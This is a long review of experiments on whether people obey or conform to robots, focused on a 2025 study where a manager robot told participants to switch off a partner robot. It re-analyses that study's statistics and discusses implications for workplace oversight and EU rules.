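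Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović (2017), in *He said, she said, it said*, gave participants conflicting instructions from a robot and an experimenter, a choice that people in the studies above did not face. They varied whether the experimenter had high or low authority, whether the robot was in the participant's ingroup or neutral, and how important the requests were.

People typically followed the robot on small matters, such as moving from one chair to another, but not on important ones, such as how to diagnose and talk to patients in a simulated medical task. Neither the experimenter's authority nor whether the robot was in the ingroup had an overall effect on most of what people did. But when the experimenter had low authority and the robot was in the ingroup, participants defied the experimenter's instruction to turn the robot off at the end and obeyed the robot instead.

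The finding comes from one combination of conditions and one of several behaviors, so it needs to be replicated. It fits the idea of delegated authority, because people stopped obeying the human when the human seemed to have little standing. But the robot giving the instructions was also the one to be switched off, so the result doesn't show whether people obeyed it as an authority or spared it as a teammate.

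### Three robots and an obviously wrong answer

Robots can also influence people without telling them to do anything. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but in 12 of 18 rounds a group of actors gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Participants repeated the wrong answer in roughly a third of those rounds.

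People conform because they think the others may know better (informational conformity) or because they want to fit in, even though they know the others are wrong (normative conformity). Normative conformity is closer to obedience, because people act against their own judgment.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, gave Asch's task to 60 adults in Plymouth, England. Twenty answered alone, 20 after three human actors and 20 after three Nao robots. The actors made people less accurate, and 83% of the wrong answers in that group matched theirs. The robots had no detectable effect, but the groups were large enough to reveal only a medium or large effect, so the robots may have had a slight influence.

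Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a local school. According to the University of Plymouth, the children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots. When the robots and a child both answered wrongly, their answers matched 74% of the time, compared with about half the time if the child had been guessing between the two wrong lines. The children did no worse in the rounds where the robots answered correctly, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. But no group of children heard other children give wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether robots sway children as much as their classmates would.

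The children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter, which would make this another case of delegated authority. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the experimenter may have given the robots some authority. While explaining the task, the experimenter called the robots by name and looked at each of them.

The adults and children also received different explanations of the study. The adults read in their information sheet that the research was about how well humans and robots tell lines apart, so an adult who heard three robots choose the wrong line could reasonably conclude that the robots had poor eyesight. The children were told that the study was an eye test. Some of the difference between adults and children may therefore come from these explanations rather than from age.

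### When adults did conform

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that earlier experiments had failed to produce conformity because the robots' answers were obviously wrong. Adults trust their own eyes on simple tasks and aren't sure how far to trust a robot. The researchers therefore chose a game with no obvious right answer.

Thirty people each played 20 rounds with three small snowman-shaped robots. In each round, the player saw a word, such as "irony," and chose the best match from six whimsical pictures. Half the players then saw how many votes each picture had, but not who had cast them. Everyone could change their choice before seeing the correct picture. In six rounds, all three robots chose the same picture, which was different from the player's.

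Players who saw the votes switched to the robots' picture in 29% of those rounds, compared with 6% for players who didn't. Ten of the 15 who saw the votes switched at least once.

Most of the switching was probably informational conformity, meaning that players switched because they thought the robots were right. When asked why they switched, most players mentioned the robots' intelligence or that several robots agreed, and nobody mentioned pressure. For the word "control," all the players chose the picture of a hand holding a tornado, and none switched when the robots disagreed.

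The robots also lost influence when they were wrong. Players who had switched and been right switched again in the next such round 55% of the time, compared with 29% for those who had switched and been wrong. People in the staged fire at Georgia Tech still followed a robot they had seen get lost, but they had less time to weigh its advice than the players did.

An unclear answer isn't enough by itself to make adults conform. In 2014, Brandstetter and colleagues tested adults with four Nao robots and found no conformity even when the lines were hard to tell apart. The picture game also made it easier for players to change their minds, because they entered a first answer on a tablet, saw anonymous votes and could revise their choice without saying anything. Adults in Asch's task answer once, aloud, and might feel silly repeating a robot's mistake. No experiment has varied these features one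 at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, later looked for both kinds of conformity in a similar game with 63 people. Players conformed more when they had more information about the robots' answers, as informational conformity predicts. They also conformed more, and felt more pressure, when they knew they were in the minority. Robots can therefore put some social pressure on adults, at least in a game where players can't be sure they are right.

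Robots can influence people without being physically present. *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports an experiment from 2022 in which 72 students at Heidelberg University answered questions alone and then again after seeing the answers of three on-screen bots. On general-knowledge questions, the conformity rate was 63.4%, which is the share of possible switches towards the bots that the students made minus the share of possible switches away. On questions of economic policy, the students moved 22.9% of the way towards the bots' opinions. The bots had human faces and nicknames, but the instructions said clearly that they were bots. However, the students had only half as long to answer the second time, and no group answered twice without seeing the bots' answers, so haste or second thoughts may explain some of the changes.

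Robots may also have more influence when people outnumber them. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) used Asch's task to study groups in which robots were the minority. They concluded in *Adults still can't resist* that a robot can produce normative conformity in adults. This is compatible with the Plymouth result, because the adults in that study sat only with robots.

### Watching another agent change its mind

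In the picture game, the robots' agreement influenced people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested whether people would also be influenced by seeing one artificial agent give in to another. In the study, 480 people in Japan took part in a text chat in which an AI agent argued for healthier eating. Most participants had a second agent, Yuu, on their side of the conversation, and it was skeptical at first. Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns in some chats and never in others. Some participants had also made small talk with Yuu beforehand.

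The researchers compared people's eating habits before the chat with how they said afterwards they would like to eat, both on five-point scales. Among people who had made small talk with Yuu, attitudes moved 0.625 points more when Yuu was persuaded than when Yuu wasn't. But the group with no second agent also moved 0.358 points more than the group with an unpersuaded Yuu. A persuaded Yuu added only about 0.27 points compared with no second agent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Without the small talk, people moved slightly less with a persuaded Yuu than with no second agent.

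The clearest effect was that people were harder to persuade when an agent disagreed with the others. This agrees with Asch's finding that conformity drops sharply when even one member of the group dissents.

After the chat, participants also reread the conversation and rated their own acceptance at each point. Their ratings jumped in the turn when Yuu gave in, but the rating procedure weakens this as evidence of influence. Before the chat, participants had practiced judging whether an agent had been persuaded. While rereading, they may have looked for a turning point in their own replies because they could see one in Yuu's.

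### Robots that leave a person out, and robots that look on

Robots can also make a person feel excluded. In 2021, Hadas Erel and colleagues had people play a ball-tossing game with two robots. When the robots passed the ball mostly to each other, people reported feeling rejected and ignored. People already tend to see robots as an outgroup because robots are machines, and two robots that appear to get along can strengthen that impression.

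How people react to a group of robots depends partly on what the robots look like. Salomons and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched videos of robots alone or in groups. People found groups of small wheeled robots more threatening and less trustworthy than a single one, but responded more positively to a group of humanoid Naos than to one Nao. Salomons and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people rated a robot that danced differently from the rest of its group as more creative but also more antisocial and less cooperative. People might give the same unfavorable ratings to a robot that keeps making mistakes next to a competent one.

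In 2020, Connolly and colleagues had an actor abuse a robot in front of a participant while other robots looked on. Participants were more likely to step in when the other robots showed sadness than when they ignored the abuse. Yet the two groups reported similar empathy for the abused robot and were about equally likely to see its treatment as abuse. The displays of sadness may therefore have made people think a response was expected, rather than making them feel sorrier for the abused robot. The study had only 30 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

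People may object to harsh treatment of a robot that makes mistakes, even when no other robot prompts them to. Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017), in *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners*, had 80 people work in small groups with either a Nao or a computer showing a similar face. The machine recorded two of the group's answers incorrectly, and an actor in the group either corrected it calmly or insulted it. Participants saw the insults as mistreatment of the robot but not of the computer, and they felt more sympathy for the robot. The Nao hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears, which the computer could not do, so the gesture may have affected their reactions as much as the robot's body did.

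### If one robot turns against another

When a robot tells a person to act against a second robot, the person may side with the robot in charge. Players in the picture game followed robots that seemed to know better, and people may see a robot supervising a task as the best judge of whether another robot is working properly. But the robots in that game all agreed, and a single robot in charge lacks the support of a majority. If the second robot objects or keeps working, it is disagreeing with the first, and the chat experiment suggests that such disagreement weakens the first robot's influence.

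People may instead side with the target robot. If they have been building something with it, it is a teammate, and the noise-blast experiments suggest that people protect robot teammates even at a human's expense. The results on insulted robots also suggest that people would side with the target. But if a teammate keeps failing, the black sheep effect predicts that people may judge it more harshly than they would a stranger.

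Third, people may respond to the two robots as a pair. Someone who feels welcome in a close team may refuse to help one robot mistreat or switch off the other, while someone who feels left out, like the people in the ball game, has less reason to protect either. A close relationship could also make the order more convincing, because people would expect a robot that has worked with the target for a long time to recognize when it needs switching off.

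Most earlier experiments varied whether the robots were on the person's side. Wright and colleagues varied the relationship between the robots, presenting them as either old teammates or strangers. When the robots are old teammates, people should comply less if they want to preserve the team, but more if they feel left out or trust the robot in charge because it knows the other well.

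## 2025: a robot tells people to switch off another robot

Wright and colleagues tested whether people side with a robot in charge or with the robot it tells them to switch off. They ran the experiment at a behavioral science research center in downtown Chicago, where visitors could join a "research study involving robots" for points worth about six dollars. The participants were about 30 years old on average, and their ages varied more than those of the students in most earlier experiments. The results appeared in August 2025 at RO-MAN, a yearly robotics conference held that year in Eindhoven (IEEE, 2025).

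Sixty-one people took part, but the researchers discarded 11 sessions because network outages disrupted the remote control of the robots. That left 50 people, 25 in each condition. The paper doesn't report how many sessions each condition lost, and 11 is a lot for a study this small. But an outage is unlikely to depend on what a participant was about to do, so the exclusions probably didn't favor either condition.

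The robots were two Vectors, palm-sized machines from Anki, the company that also made the Cozmo robot in the experiment on bystanders. The manager robot was called Alex and the partner robot was called Kit. A researcher in another room watched through a camera and controlled both robots. Participants generally assumed the robots were autonomous and were surprised to learn at the end that they weren't.

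The participant stood at one end of a table next to a stack of printed tower plans. A black line crossed the table halfway down, and colored cardboard blocks lay behind it. The manager robot told the participant which tower to build, and the participant asked the partner robot for one block at a time, for instance "bring me the red block." A second researcher explained these roles at the start and returned between builds to reset the blocks.

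The researcher said the study was about teamwork between people and robots and how different training methods affect a robot's behavior. Participants also heard that the robots might give them instructions, but nobody told them whether they had to follow them. The researchers had backed the manager robot's title but not any particular order. Doing what it said was therefore compliance, and calling it obedience would require further evidence.

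### Teammates or strangers

The two conditions differed in what the researcher and the robots said. In the ingroup condition, the researcher told participants that the team had trained the robots together "using the same algorithm." The manager robot said that it and Kit made "a pretty great team," and the partner robot replied that they had been talking about the task all day. In the outgroup condition, the researcher said that the robots had trained independently with different algorithms. The manager robot said that they had never trained together, and both robots politely said they looked forward to the work.

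These lines changed how people saw the two robots. After the session, participants in the ingroup condition rated the robots' entitativity, the degree to which they seemed a single unit, at 5.05 on average, compared with 3.09 in the outgroup condition. The average ratings for having a shared history were 5.81 and 2.86, respectively.

One line conveyed information about Kit's trouble as well as the robots' relationship. In the ingroup condition, the manager robot said, "Sometimes Kit needs additional time to calibrate." In the outgroup condition, it said that robots sometimes need time to calibrate, so Kit probably did too. The ingroup version is better evidence that Kit's trouble will pass, because it comes from a robot that supposedly knows Kit well. It gave people a practical reason to wait, whatever they felt about the robots' friendship.

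### Four towers and three instructions

Everyone built the same four towers in the same order and saw the same scripted errors. The manager robot gave the same three instructions, word for word, in both conditions.

| Tower | What the partner robot did | What the manager robot told the person to do | People who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Drove clumsily | Nothing (it only commented) | |
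| **2** | Brought a block of the wrong color | Walk around the table and get the right block | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| **3** | Ran a block into the wall and got stuck | Pick up the partner robot and move it back to the preparation area | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| **4** | Rammed a block into the tower, then drove in circles | Pick up the partner robot, turn it off and finish alone | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Wright and colleagues intended each instruction to be more drastic than the one before, and they predicted that compliance would fall with each one. But the instructions also differed in tone. The manager robot's request for the right block began with "Please." Its instruction to move the partner robot got the least compliance. That instruction began with "You can just grab," which sounds more like permission than an order. For the shutdown, the manager robot gave a plain command and explained that the partner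 robot was "impeding you."

Tone can't fully explain the low figures. In the German experiment, an experimenter told people only that they could switch off the robot if they liked, and 41 of 42 did so when the robot didn't object. The partner robot in Chicago didn't object either.

All 50 participants built the towers in the sequence that the manager robot set. They were evidently willing to let it direct the building, and began to resist when it told them to bypass or handle the other robot. However, they lost nothing by following the sequence, and the printed plans beside them made it seem to come from the researchers as much as from the robot.

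### The difference between the conditions

Two members of the team watched the recordings separately and agreed on how to classify every response. They counted a response as compliance only if the person did exactly what the manager robot told them to do.

People in the ingroup condition complied with 25.33% of the instructions (19 of 75), and people in the outgroup condition with 42.67% (32 of 75). Each condition had 25 people, who each heard three instructions. Across both conditions, 28, 8 and 15 people followed the three instructions, which gives the same total of 51 out of 150, or 34%. The paper also reports how many people in each condition turned the robot off, and the remaining figures come from subtraction.

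| | Ingroup condition | Outgroup condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Getting the block and moving the robot, combined** | 14 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 36 of 100 |
| **Turning the robot off** | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 15 of 50 |
| **All instructions** | 19 of 75 | 32 of 75 | 51 of 150 |

The 150 responses are not 150 independent pieces of evidence, because each person gave three of them. Someone who dislikes taking orders from a toy-sized robot may ignore all three. A simple chi-square test that overlooked this would put the p-value for the difference between the conditions at about .025. Wright and colleagues instead used a mixed-effects model, which can be written as follows:

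log-odds of complying = baseline + condition + instruction + participant

The odds of complying are the probability that a person complies divided by the probability that they don't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The condition and instruction terms are fixed effects, which are the same for everybody. The participant term is a random effect, which lets each person be more or less compliant than average. Without it, the model would treat three refusals by the same person as independent.

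The coefficient for the outgroup condition was 1.01 (SE = 0.48, p = .035). For a given person and instruction, the estimated odds of complying are therefore about 2.7 times as high when the robots are strangers (e^1.01 ≈ 2.7).

The 2.7 multiplies the odds of complying, not the probability. Someone with a 25% chance of complying has odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying these by 2.7 gives odds of about 0.9 to 1, or a chance of roughly 48%. The raw counts give a smaller odds ratio of about 2.2 (32 compliant responses against 43 others in one condition, and 19 against 56 in the other). The model's figure is larger because it compares people with the same general tendency to comply, while the raw counts pool people with different tendencies, which pulls the odds ratio towards 1.

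The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.07 to 7.0 for the odds ratio, so the robots' relationship could have had almost no effect or a very large one. The evidence that it reduced compliance is reasonable for a first experiment, but it would have disappeared if a few participants had decided differently.

In the model, the odds that people would get the right block were about 9.6 times the odds that they would move the partner robot and 3.7 times the odds that they would turn it off. Both differences were statistically significant after a Tukey correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make several comparisons. But compliance rose from 16% for moving the robot to 30% for the more severe instruction, turning it off, though this rise could be due to chance. Wright and colleagues claim only some support for their prediction about severity, which is reasonable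 given this result.

### The order to switch the robot off

The paper's title refers to turning a robot off, but its main statistical result pools all three instructions. Fifteen of the 50 participants (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%) obeyed the shutdown order, so most people in this situation would probably leave the robot on.

Ten of those 15 were in the outgroup condition and five in the ingroup condition. A rate of 40% looks very different from one of 20%, but the groups are small. If the robots' relationship made no difference, the best guess would be that 7.5 people in each group turned the robot off and 17.5 left it on. Each of the four actual counts is 2.5 away from its expected value. The chi-square statistic squares each of these gaps, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

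2 × (2.5² ÷ 7.5) + 2 × (2.5² ÷ 17.5) ≈ 2.4

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 12% of the time (p ≈ .12). Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ .22. By Newcombe's method, the true difference could range from 5 percentage points in the opposite direction to 42 points in the observed direction. The experiment therefore hasn't established that people are less willing to switch off a robot that is an old teammate of the robot giving the order.

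The study also gives no reason to think the shutdown order is an exception. The gap between the conditions was 20 percentage points for turning the robot off and 16 points for the other two instructions combined. The published model has no term for whether the relationship mattered more for one instruction than another, and 50 people would be too few to find out. About 80 people in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 40% on the shutdown order alone.

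It is harder to say why the other 35 people left the robot on. Every participant finished the last tower, but Wright and colleagues don't describe how these 35 did so with a robot that had just been driving in circles. If the robot started behaving normally while they hesitated, they no longer had that reason to turn it off. Some may also not have known how to turn it off, since the description of the procedure doesn't mention anyone showing them. That probably explains few of the Chicago refusals, however, because the researchers recorded nobody who partly followed the shutdown order, for example by picking up the robot and then failing to find the button.

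### People who helped the robot instead

The responses to the stuck robot are more informative, because many people did something other than comply or wait. Eleven of the 25 people in the ingroup condition helped the partner robot, compared with 4 of 25 in the outgroup condition. The helpers moved the block away from the wall so that the robot could push it again, and often encouraged the robot aloud. Wright and colleagues report the counts without testing the difference, which is significant by a chi-square test (p ≈ .03) but not quite by Fisher's test (p ≈ .06).

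Helping the robot is better evidence of siding with it than leaving it alone is. Someone who doesn't remove the robot when the manager tells them to may not have heard the instruction or may be unsure what to do, but someone who responds by resetting the block for the robot has chosen to do something else.

Seven others, three in the ingroup condition and four in the outgroup condition, took the trapped block themselves without touching the robot. The researchers called this partial compliance because it advanced the building task, as the manager robot wanted. Counting these seven as compliant would raise the rate for that instruction from 16% to 30%, the same as for the shutdown order. If each person fell into only one category, 20 of the 50 neither helped nor complied, even partly.

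People who helped the robot may have felt sorry for it, but they had another good reason to help. One person in the ingroup condition said that the robot was doing its best and needed encouragement, and asked, "How else will he learn?" The researcher had said that the study was about training methods and that the team wanted to see how the robots worked with a person. Giving the robot another chance was a sensible way to help with such a study, since removing it left less to observe.

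In their written answers, six people in each condition said they had wanted to help the partner robot. If the ingroup dialogue had mainly increased people's sympathy, more people in that condition would probably have mentioned wanting to help. One outgroup participant complied reluctantly, and described giving Kit time and encouragement before finally doing what the manager robot had asked.

Of the people who turned the robot off, one of the five in the ingroup condition and four of the ten in the outgroup condition told it "sorry." Another outgroup participant apologized after moving it. Wright and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt the order undermined the robot's work and called for an apology. Similarly, some people in Eindhoven apologized to the iCat as they put off turning its dial. Saying sorry can be a reflex, and six apologies are too few to compare the conditions,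 but they do show that people can comply with a robot's order and still treat the other robot as someone they owe an explanation.

### A bossy manager that got more compliance

Participants then rated each robot's warmth and competence and how uncomfortable it made them. Those in the ingroup condition rated the partner robot as more competent (an average of 5.03 against 4.33), although it had made the same mistakes in both conditions. They also rated the manager robot as warmer (3.82 against 3.03) and were more comfortable with the idea of the partner robot helping them with a task (5.40 against 4.56). Ratings of the partner robot's warmth, the manager robot's competence and the discomfort either robot caused did not differ significantly between conditions.

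Wright and colleagues read the positive ratings as ingroup favoritism. The evidence for each rating is thin, with p-values between .029 and .041. A strict correction for the six comparisons of warmth, competence and discomfort would require a value below about .008. Participants also gave the ratings at the end of the session, after the groups had behaved differently. They may have come to think better of a robot they had helped, or worse of one they had switched off, to justify what they did.

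Twelve people in the outgroup condition expressed a negative attitude towards the manager robot in their written answers, compared with six in the ingroup condition. They called it "bossy" and "a bit mean." People in the outgroup condition still complied more, so liking the robot probably wasn't why they followed its instructions.

One would expect this if the manager robot's influence came from its position. A robot that chats about its great team may seem like a colleague making suggestions, while a colder one may seem like a boss. People may also have called the robot bossy because they had done what it said and regretted it. The experiment didn't measure how much authority people thought the manager robot had, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

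### Did people join the team or respect it?

Wright and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower compliance in the ingroup condition. One is that participants came to see themselves as part of the robots' team, which would give them a reason to be patient with a struggling member. They had worked with the robots on a shared task, and the two robots already formed a group that a newcomer could join.

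The other explanation is that participants stayed outside the team but respected the bond between the robots. The manager robot talked about Kit in a friendly and forgiving way. People may have followed its example and been tolerant of the partner robot because the two robots seemed tolerant of each other.

The questionnaire measured how closely people thought the robots belonged together (entitativity), but the published measures don't include how much people felt they themselves belonged with the robots. Both explanations therefore fit the high entitativity ratings. People saw the manager robot as warmer and had a higher opinion of the partner robot, which fits better with the idea that they had joined the team. But they didn't find the partner robot any warmer, and about as many people in each condition wrote that they wanted to help it.

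The respect explanation does not easily account for the manager robot's instructions. If people took their cue from how the manager robot treated Kit, its order to pick Kit up and turn it off was a much more direct cue than its friendly remarks. For the explanation to hold, participants would have to follow the remarks while ignoring the commands. Some may have done that, particularly if a sudden order against an old teammate struck them as odd.

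An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the robots act devoted to each other but cold to the person. People who protect the partner robot only if they feel included should then comply as much as people did with the strangers, while those who simply respect the robots' bond should still hold back.

Neither explanation accounts for the remark about calibration. People in the ingroup condition may have waited simply because a well-informed robot had told them that waiting sometimes works, which has nothing to do with groups. The remark also gave them an excuse for the partner robot's mistakes, which would also explain why they rated that robot as more competent. Giving people in both conditions the same remark would easily remove the problem.

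The phrase "same algorithm" could also have made people doubt the manager robot's instructions, since the robot driving in circles ran the same software. The ratings don't support this, because people in the ingroup condition didn't find the manager robot significantly less competent. People also seem able to assign blame quite precisely. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), where a single robot could appear to house two agents, participants connected its failures with one agent or the other.

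### Reluctance to pick up a robot

Wright and colleagues raise a simpler possible explanation for the difference between the instructions. People only had to walk around a table to get the right block, but to move the partner robot or turn it off, they had to pick up somebody else's unfamiliar machine. They may have held back for fear of breaking it, however severe the instruction seemed.

The seven people who took the trapped block but left the robot where it was fit this well, since they were willing to do the robot's job but not to handle it. But more people turned the robot off than moved it, even though turning it off required at least as much handling. They may have been more willing by then because the robot had become a nuisance, or because the manager robot had given the order more firmly.

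Reluctance to touch the robots can't easily explain the difference between the conditions, because both groups would have had to touch the same machine in the same way. It could explain the difference only if a robot seemed more private or more fragile to people when its old friend was at the table.

The Israeli experiment with the robotic arm gives some idea of what happens without this obstacle. Participants had finished their task and moved to a side table, where they sat next to a power switch separate from the arm. Oberlender and Erel report no refusals, but a human researcher made the request, and switching the arm off was supposed to protect it. Either difference could also have made people more willing. Putting a switch for the partner robot on the participant's table would test the effect of touch alone.

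### What "denying the robot's agency" meant

Wright and colleagues designed the instructions to escalate from taking over the partner robot's work, to moving the robot, to "denying the partner robot's agency" (its ability to act on its own) by shutting it off. A participant did this by picking up the small robot, which was going in circles, and turning off its power during the last tower of the session.

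Switching off the Chicago robot was a milder act than erasing the iCat's memory while it pleaded, which every participant in Eindhoven did when a person told them to. The Chicago robot made no plea in the published script, and nobody said it would lose anything, yet only 30% of participants switched it off. The severity of the act doesn't explain this difference, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that it would be rash to attribute all of it to a robot giving the order.

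The partner robot also had no agency to lose, because a researcher was steering it through a list of planned mistakes. The experiment depends more on whether participants thought it had agency. They mostly believed it was autonomous, but that word can describe a machine with aims of its own or one that just runs by itself, like a robot vacuum cleaner. The researchers classified the written answers by whether people saw the manager robot as undermining its partner, but they don't report how many did. They also don't report asking people whether being turned off was worse for the robot than being moved.

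The manager robot's wording, like the design, may have made it easier for people to turn off Kit, the partner robot. The manager said "them" when it told people to move Kit and "it" when it told people to turn Kit off. If anyone noticed, the change of pronoun would have made the shutdown sound more like dealing with an object.

The order of severity in the design is plausible, but it is the researchers' assumption about how people would see the acts. Some participants may have thought a robot driving in circles was already out of control, so turning it off would be more like stopping a runaway toy than overruling a colleague. Taking over its delivery job while it was still working might even seem the greater slight.

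### The missing comparisons

The most important missing group is one with a human manager. Without it, nobody can tell whether the shutdown rate was only 30% because a robot gave the order or because people dislike switching off a robot they are working with. In the Polish file-renaming experiment that SWPS University describes, people obeyed a robot supervisor less than a human one, but their task did not involve acting against anybody. The Chicago experiment could add the missing group by having a person sit at the table and read the manager robot's lines word for word. If that doubled the shutdown rate to 60%, about 42 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

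A group that saw the errors without hearing any instructions would show how much the manager robot influenced people. Someone who needs a red block and gets a blue one may well fetch the red one unprompted, so some of the 28 people who followed that instruction would probably have done so anyway. Others might have picked up the spinning robot without being told. The order could conceivably even have discouraged people, since the Toronto experiment found that a robot with power over rewards was less persuasive than one acting as a peer.

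Unlike the Milgram and Manitoba procedures, the published procedure has no prods for people who hesitated. The 30% who turned off the partner robot did so without being prodded, so that figure is not closely comparable to the obedience rates in those experiments. Some of the 35 people who left it on might have given in if told "Please continue," and others might have argued. Their answers would have shown whether they were protecting the robot, doubting the manager or waiting to see what happened.

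Everyone received the instructions in the same order, which makes it hard to interpret differences in how people responded to them. By the time people heard the shutdown order, they had seen the partner robot fail three times before and had more reason to be fed up with it, which could make them more likely to obey. They may also have ignored the manager robot twice without consequences, which could make them less likely to obey. Shuffling the order would help, but each instruction also followed a different kind of mistake. A cleaner design would show everyone the same fault, such as driving in circles, and give each person only one randomly chosen instruction.

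A follow-up study would need to make the researchers' wishes clearer, whatever it used as the manager. The researchers had told people to ask the partner robot for blocks and had said that they wanted to see the robots working with a person. The manager robot then told people to stop using the partner robot. Participants who refused may have been loyal to the team of robots or to the researchers' plan. People in both conditions heard the researchers' instructions, so loyalty to the plan explains the low compliance overall better than it explains the gap between the groups. The researcher could test whether people were waiting for a human's permission by telling them that the manager robot could change the plan.

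Nobody appears to have published a replication by December 2026. A related paper, *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), addresses how the legitimacy of an agent's power affects whether people comply with it. The Chicago experiment left a similar question open, because its participants knew that the robot was called a manager but not what orders it had the right to give.

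## What the findings mean for workplaces with several robots and human operators

When one robot tells a worker to switch off another, the worker may obey even though the second robot is working properly. The worker may also leave a faulty robot running, perhaps because the order came from a machine or because the faulty robot seemed likeable.

People in the staged fire trusted a robot too much when they followed one they had seen get lost. In Chicago, 35 of 50 participants ignored another robot's reasonable order to switch off a robot that had been driving in circles. Every order in Chicago followed a visible fault, so the experiment did not test how often people would obey an unreasonable order to switch off a robot that was working well.

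### A thousand shutdown orders

An invented example shows how the two mistakes are connected. Suppose robots at a large site give 1,000 shutdown orders, 900 of them for faulty robots, and the operators cannot tell which. The operators will obey justified and unjustified orders at the same rate. The table uses the 20% and 40% rates from the two Chicago conditions, although the difference between them could be due to chance.

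| Orders obeyed | Faulty robots left running | Sound robots switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** (robots presented as old teammates) | 720 | 20 |
| **40%** (robots presented as strangers) | 540 | 40 |
| **100%** (operators always obey) | 0 | 100 |

If operators obey 20% of the orders, for instance, they ignore 720 of the 900 justified ones and leave those faulty robots running. They also obey 20 of the 100 unjustified orders and stop 20 sound robots.

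Wright and colleagues suggest that presenting robots as an ingroup may be a promising way to prevent breakdowns in teamwork. In this example, friendlier dialogue that lowered compliance from 40% to 20% would prevent 20 sound robots from being stopped but leave 180 more faulty ones running. That is worthwhile only if wrongly stopping a robot does more than nine times as much harm as leaving a faulty one on.

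The same trade-off holds at any rate of compliance. If operators obey a fraction c of the orders, each faulty robot left running costs L and each sound robot stopped costs S, the total cost is:

900 × (1 − c) × L + 100 × c × S

The cost is linear in c, so the cheapest policy is either to obey every order or to obey none. Obeying every order is cheaper whenever S is less than nine times L. This will often be true in a warehouse, where restarting a working robot may take a few minutes and a faulty one may hit someone.

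However, the results of full compliance depend on how reliable the robot giving the orders is. If that robot broke down, or an intruder took control of it, the proportions might reverse, with 100 justified orders and 900 unjustified ones. Operators who always obeyed would then switch off 900 working robots.

Operators can reduce both mistakes only if they can judge whether an order is justified. Suppose examining the target robot gave them the right answer nine times out of ten, whether the robot was faulty or sound. With the original 900 justified orders and 100 unjustified ones, they would leave 90 faulty robots running and stop 10 sound ones. Both figures are lower than at 20% or 40% compliance. Compared with always obeying, the check prevents 90 wrongful shutdowns but leaves 90 faulty robots on, so it is worthwhile only where a wrongful shutdown does more harm than leaving a faulty robot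 running. Where stopping a robot is safe and causes little disruption, operators should stop it first and examine it afterwards.

The example assumes that friendly dialogue makes people equally reluctant to follow good and bad orders, but it might instead make them think harder about each one. An experimenter could test this by having the manager robot give the same order about a robot that is plainly failing and about one that is working well. Friendly dialogue would widen the gap between the two compliance rates if it improved people's judgment, and would lower both rates if it only made people reluctant.

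### Helping operators judge an order

A robot ordering a shutdown could say that the shift supervisor had approved the order or that it was applying a particular site rule. This would probably increase compliance, since Milgram's participants obeyed a fellow volunteer more when the experimenter had expressly given him power. But operators would also be more likely to obey mistaken orders, unless they could check the approval somewhere that the robot could not alter.

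Operators also need a reason they can check. An operator told that a robot has overshot the marked line on its last three trips can look at the floor or the log, but one told only that it "has failed" has nothing to look for. The Eindhoven students with the hammers had no such way to check the laptop's assessment. The evidence should also be independent of the robot giving the order. If a faulty camera leads that robot to report wrongly that another is off course, images from the same camera will repeat the error.

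Robots should also be easy to stop. With a fixed switch, operators would not have to handle the robot, and having to do so may have put some people off in Chicago. Operators should be able to use the switch without any robot's order or agreement. It should also work on the robot giving orders, because a faulty manager robot would otherwise be the hardest machine on the site to stop.

How a robot stops may influence what operators do next time. A slow folding movement like the one in the Israeli experiment might make a routine shutdown less unpleasant, but it would be unsuitable in an emergency if it delayed the stop.

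A named person also has to be responsible for deciding whether to follow a robot's order. Otherwise, the operator may assume that the order must be obeyed, while the supervisor assumes that the operator will use common sense. Naming someone also gives the operator a person to ask, as some of the Hungarian students did when a robot pleaded with them. Because asking takes time, a sensible arrangement would let the operator on the spot stop any robot that looks dangerous and let the supervisor decide when to restart it.

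The way robots talk about each other is harder to get right. Wright and colleagues point out that they changed only small details of phrasing between the conditions, so a company might unintentionally change how its staff respond to orders by giving its robots a chattier script. It could keep the chat for routine work and give safety instructions in fixed, neutral wording, but this may not be enough, because people in Chicago responded differently to identical instructions after different conversations.

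It would be safer for robots to share facts about each other's condition, such as "Kit has recalibrated twice today," than remarks about their relationship, such as "Kit and I make a great team." The facts help an operator decide whether to wait.

### What European rules require

Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, are relevant to these choices. ISO 10218, an international standard for industrial robots, adds technical detail. Neither law's main requirements on stopping and oversight applied yet in early December 2026.

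| Rule | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 14** | People can oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| **Machinery Regulation** | Machines have safe stop controls, and autonomous mobile machines have a human supervisor | Mostly applies from January 20, 2027 |
| **ISO 10218:2025** | Industrial robots have emergency, protective and normal stops | In use since February 2025 |

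The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Chicago participants mostly had the opposite problem of ignoring a machine that was right, and the article contains no matching warning about that.

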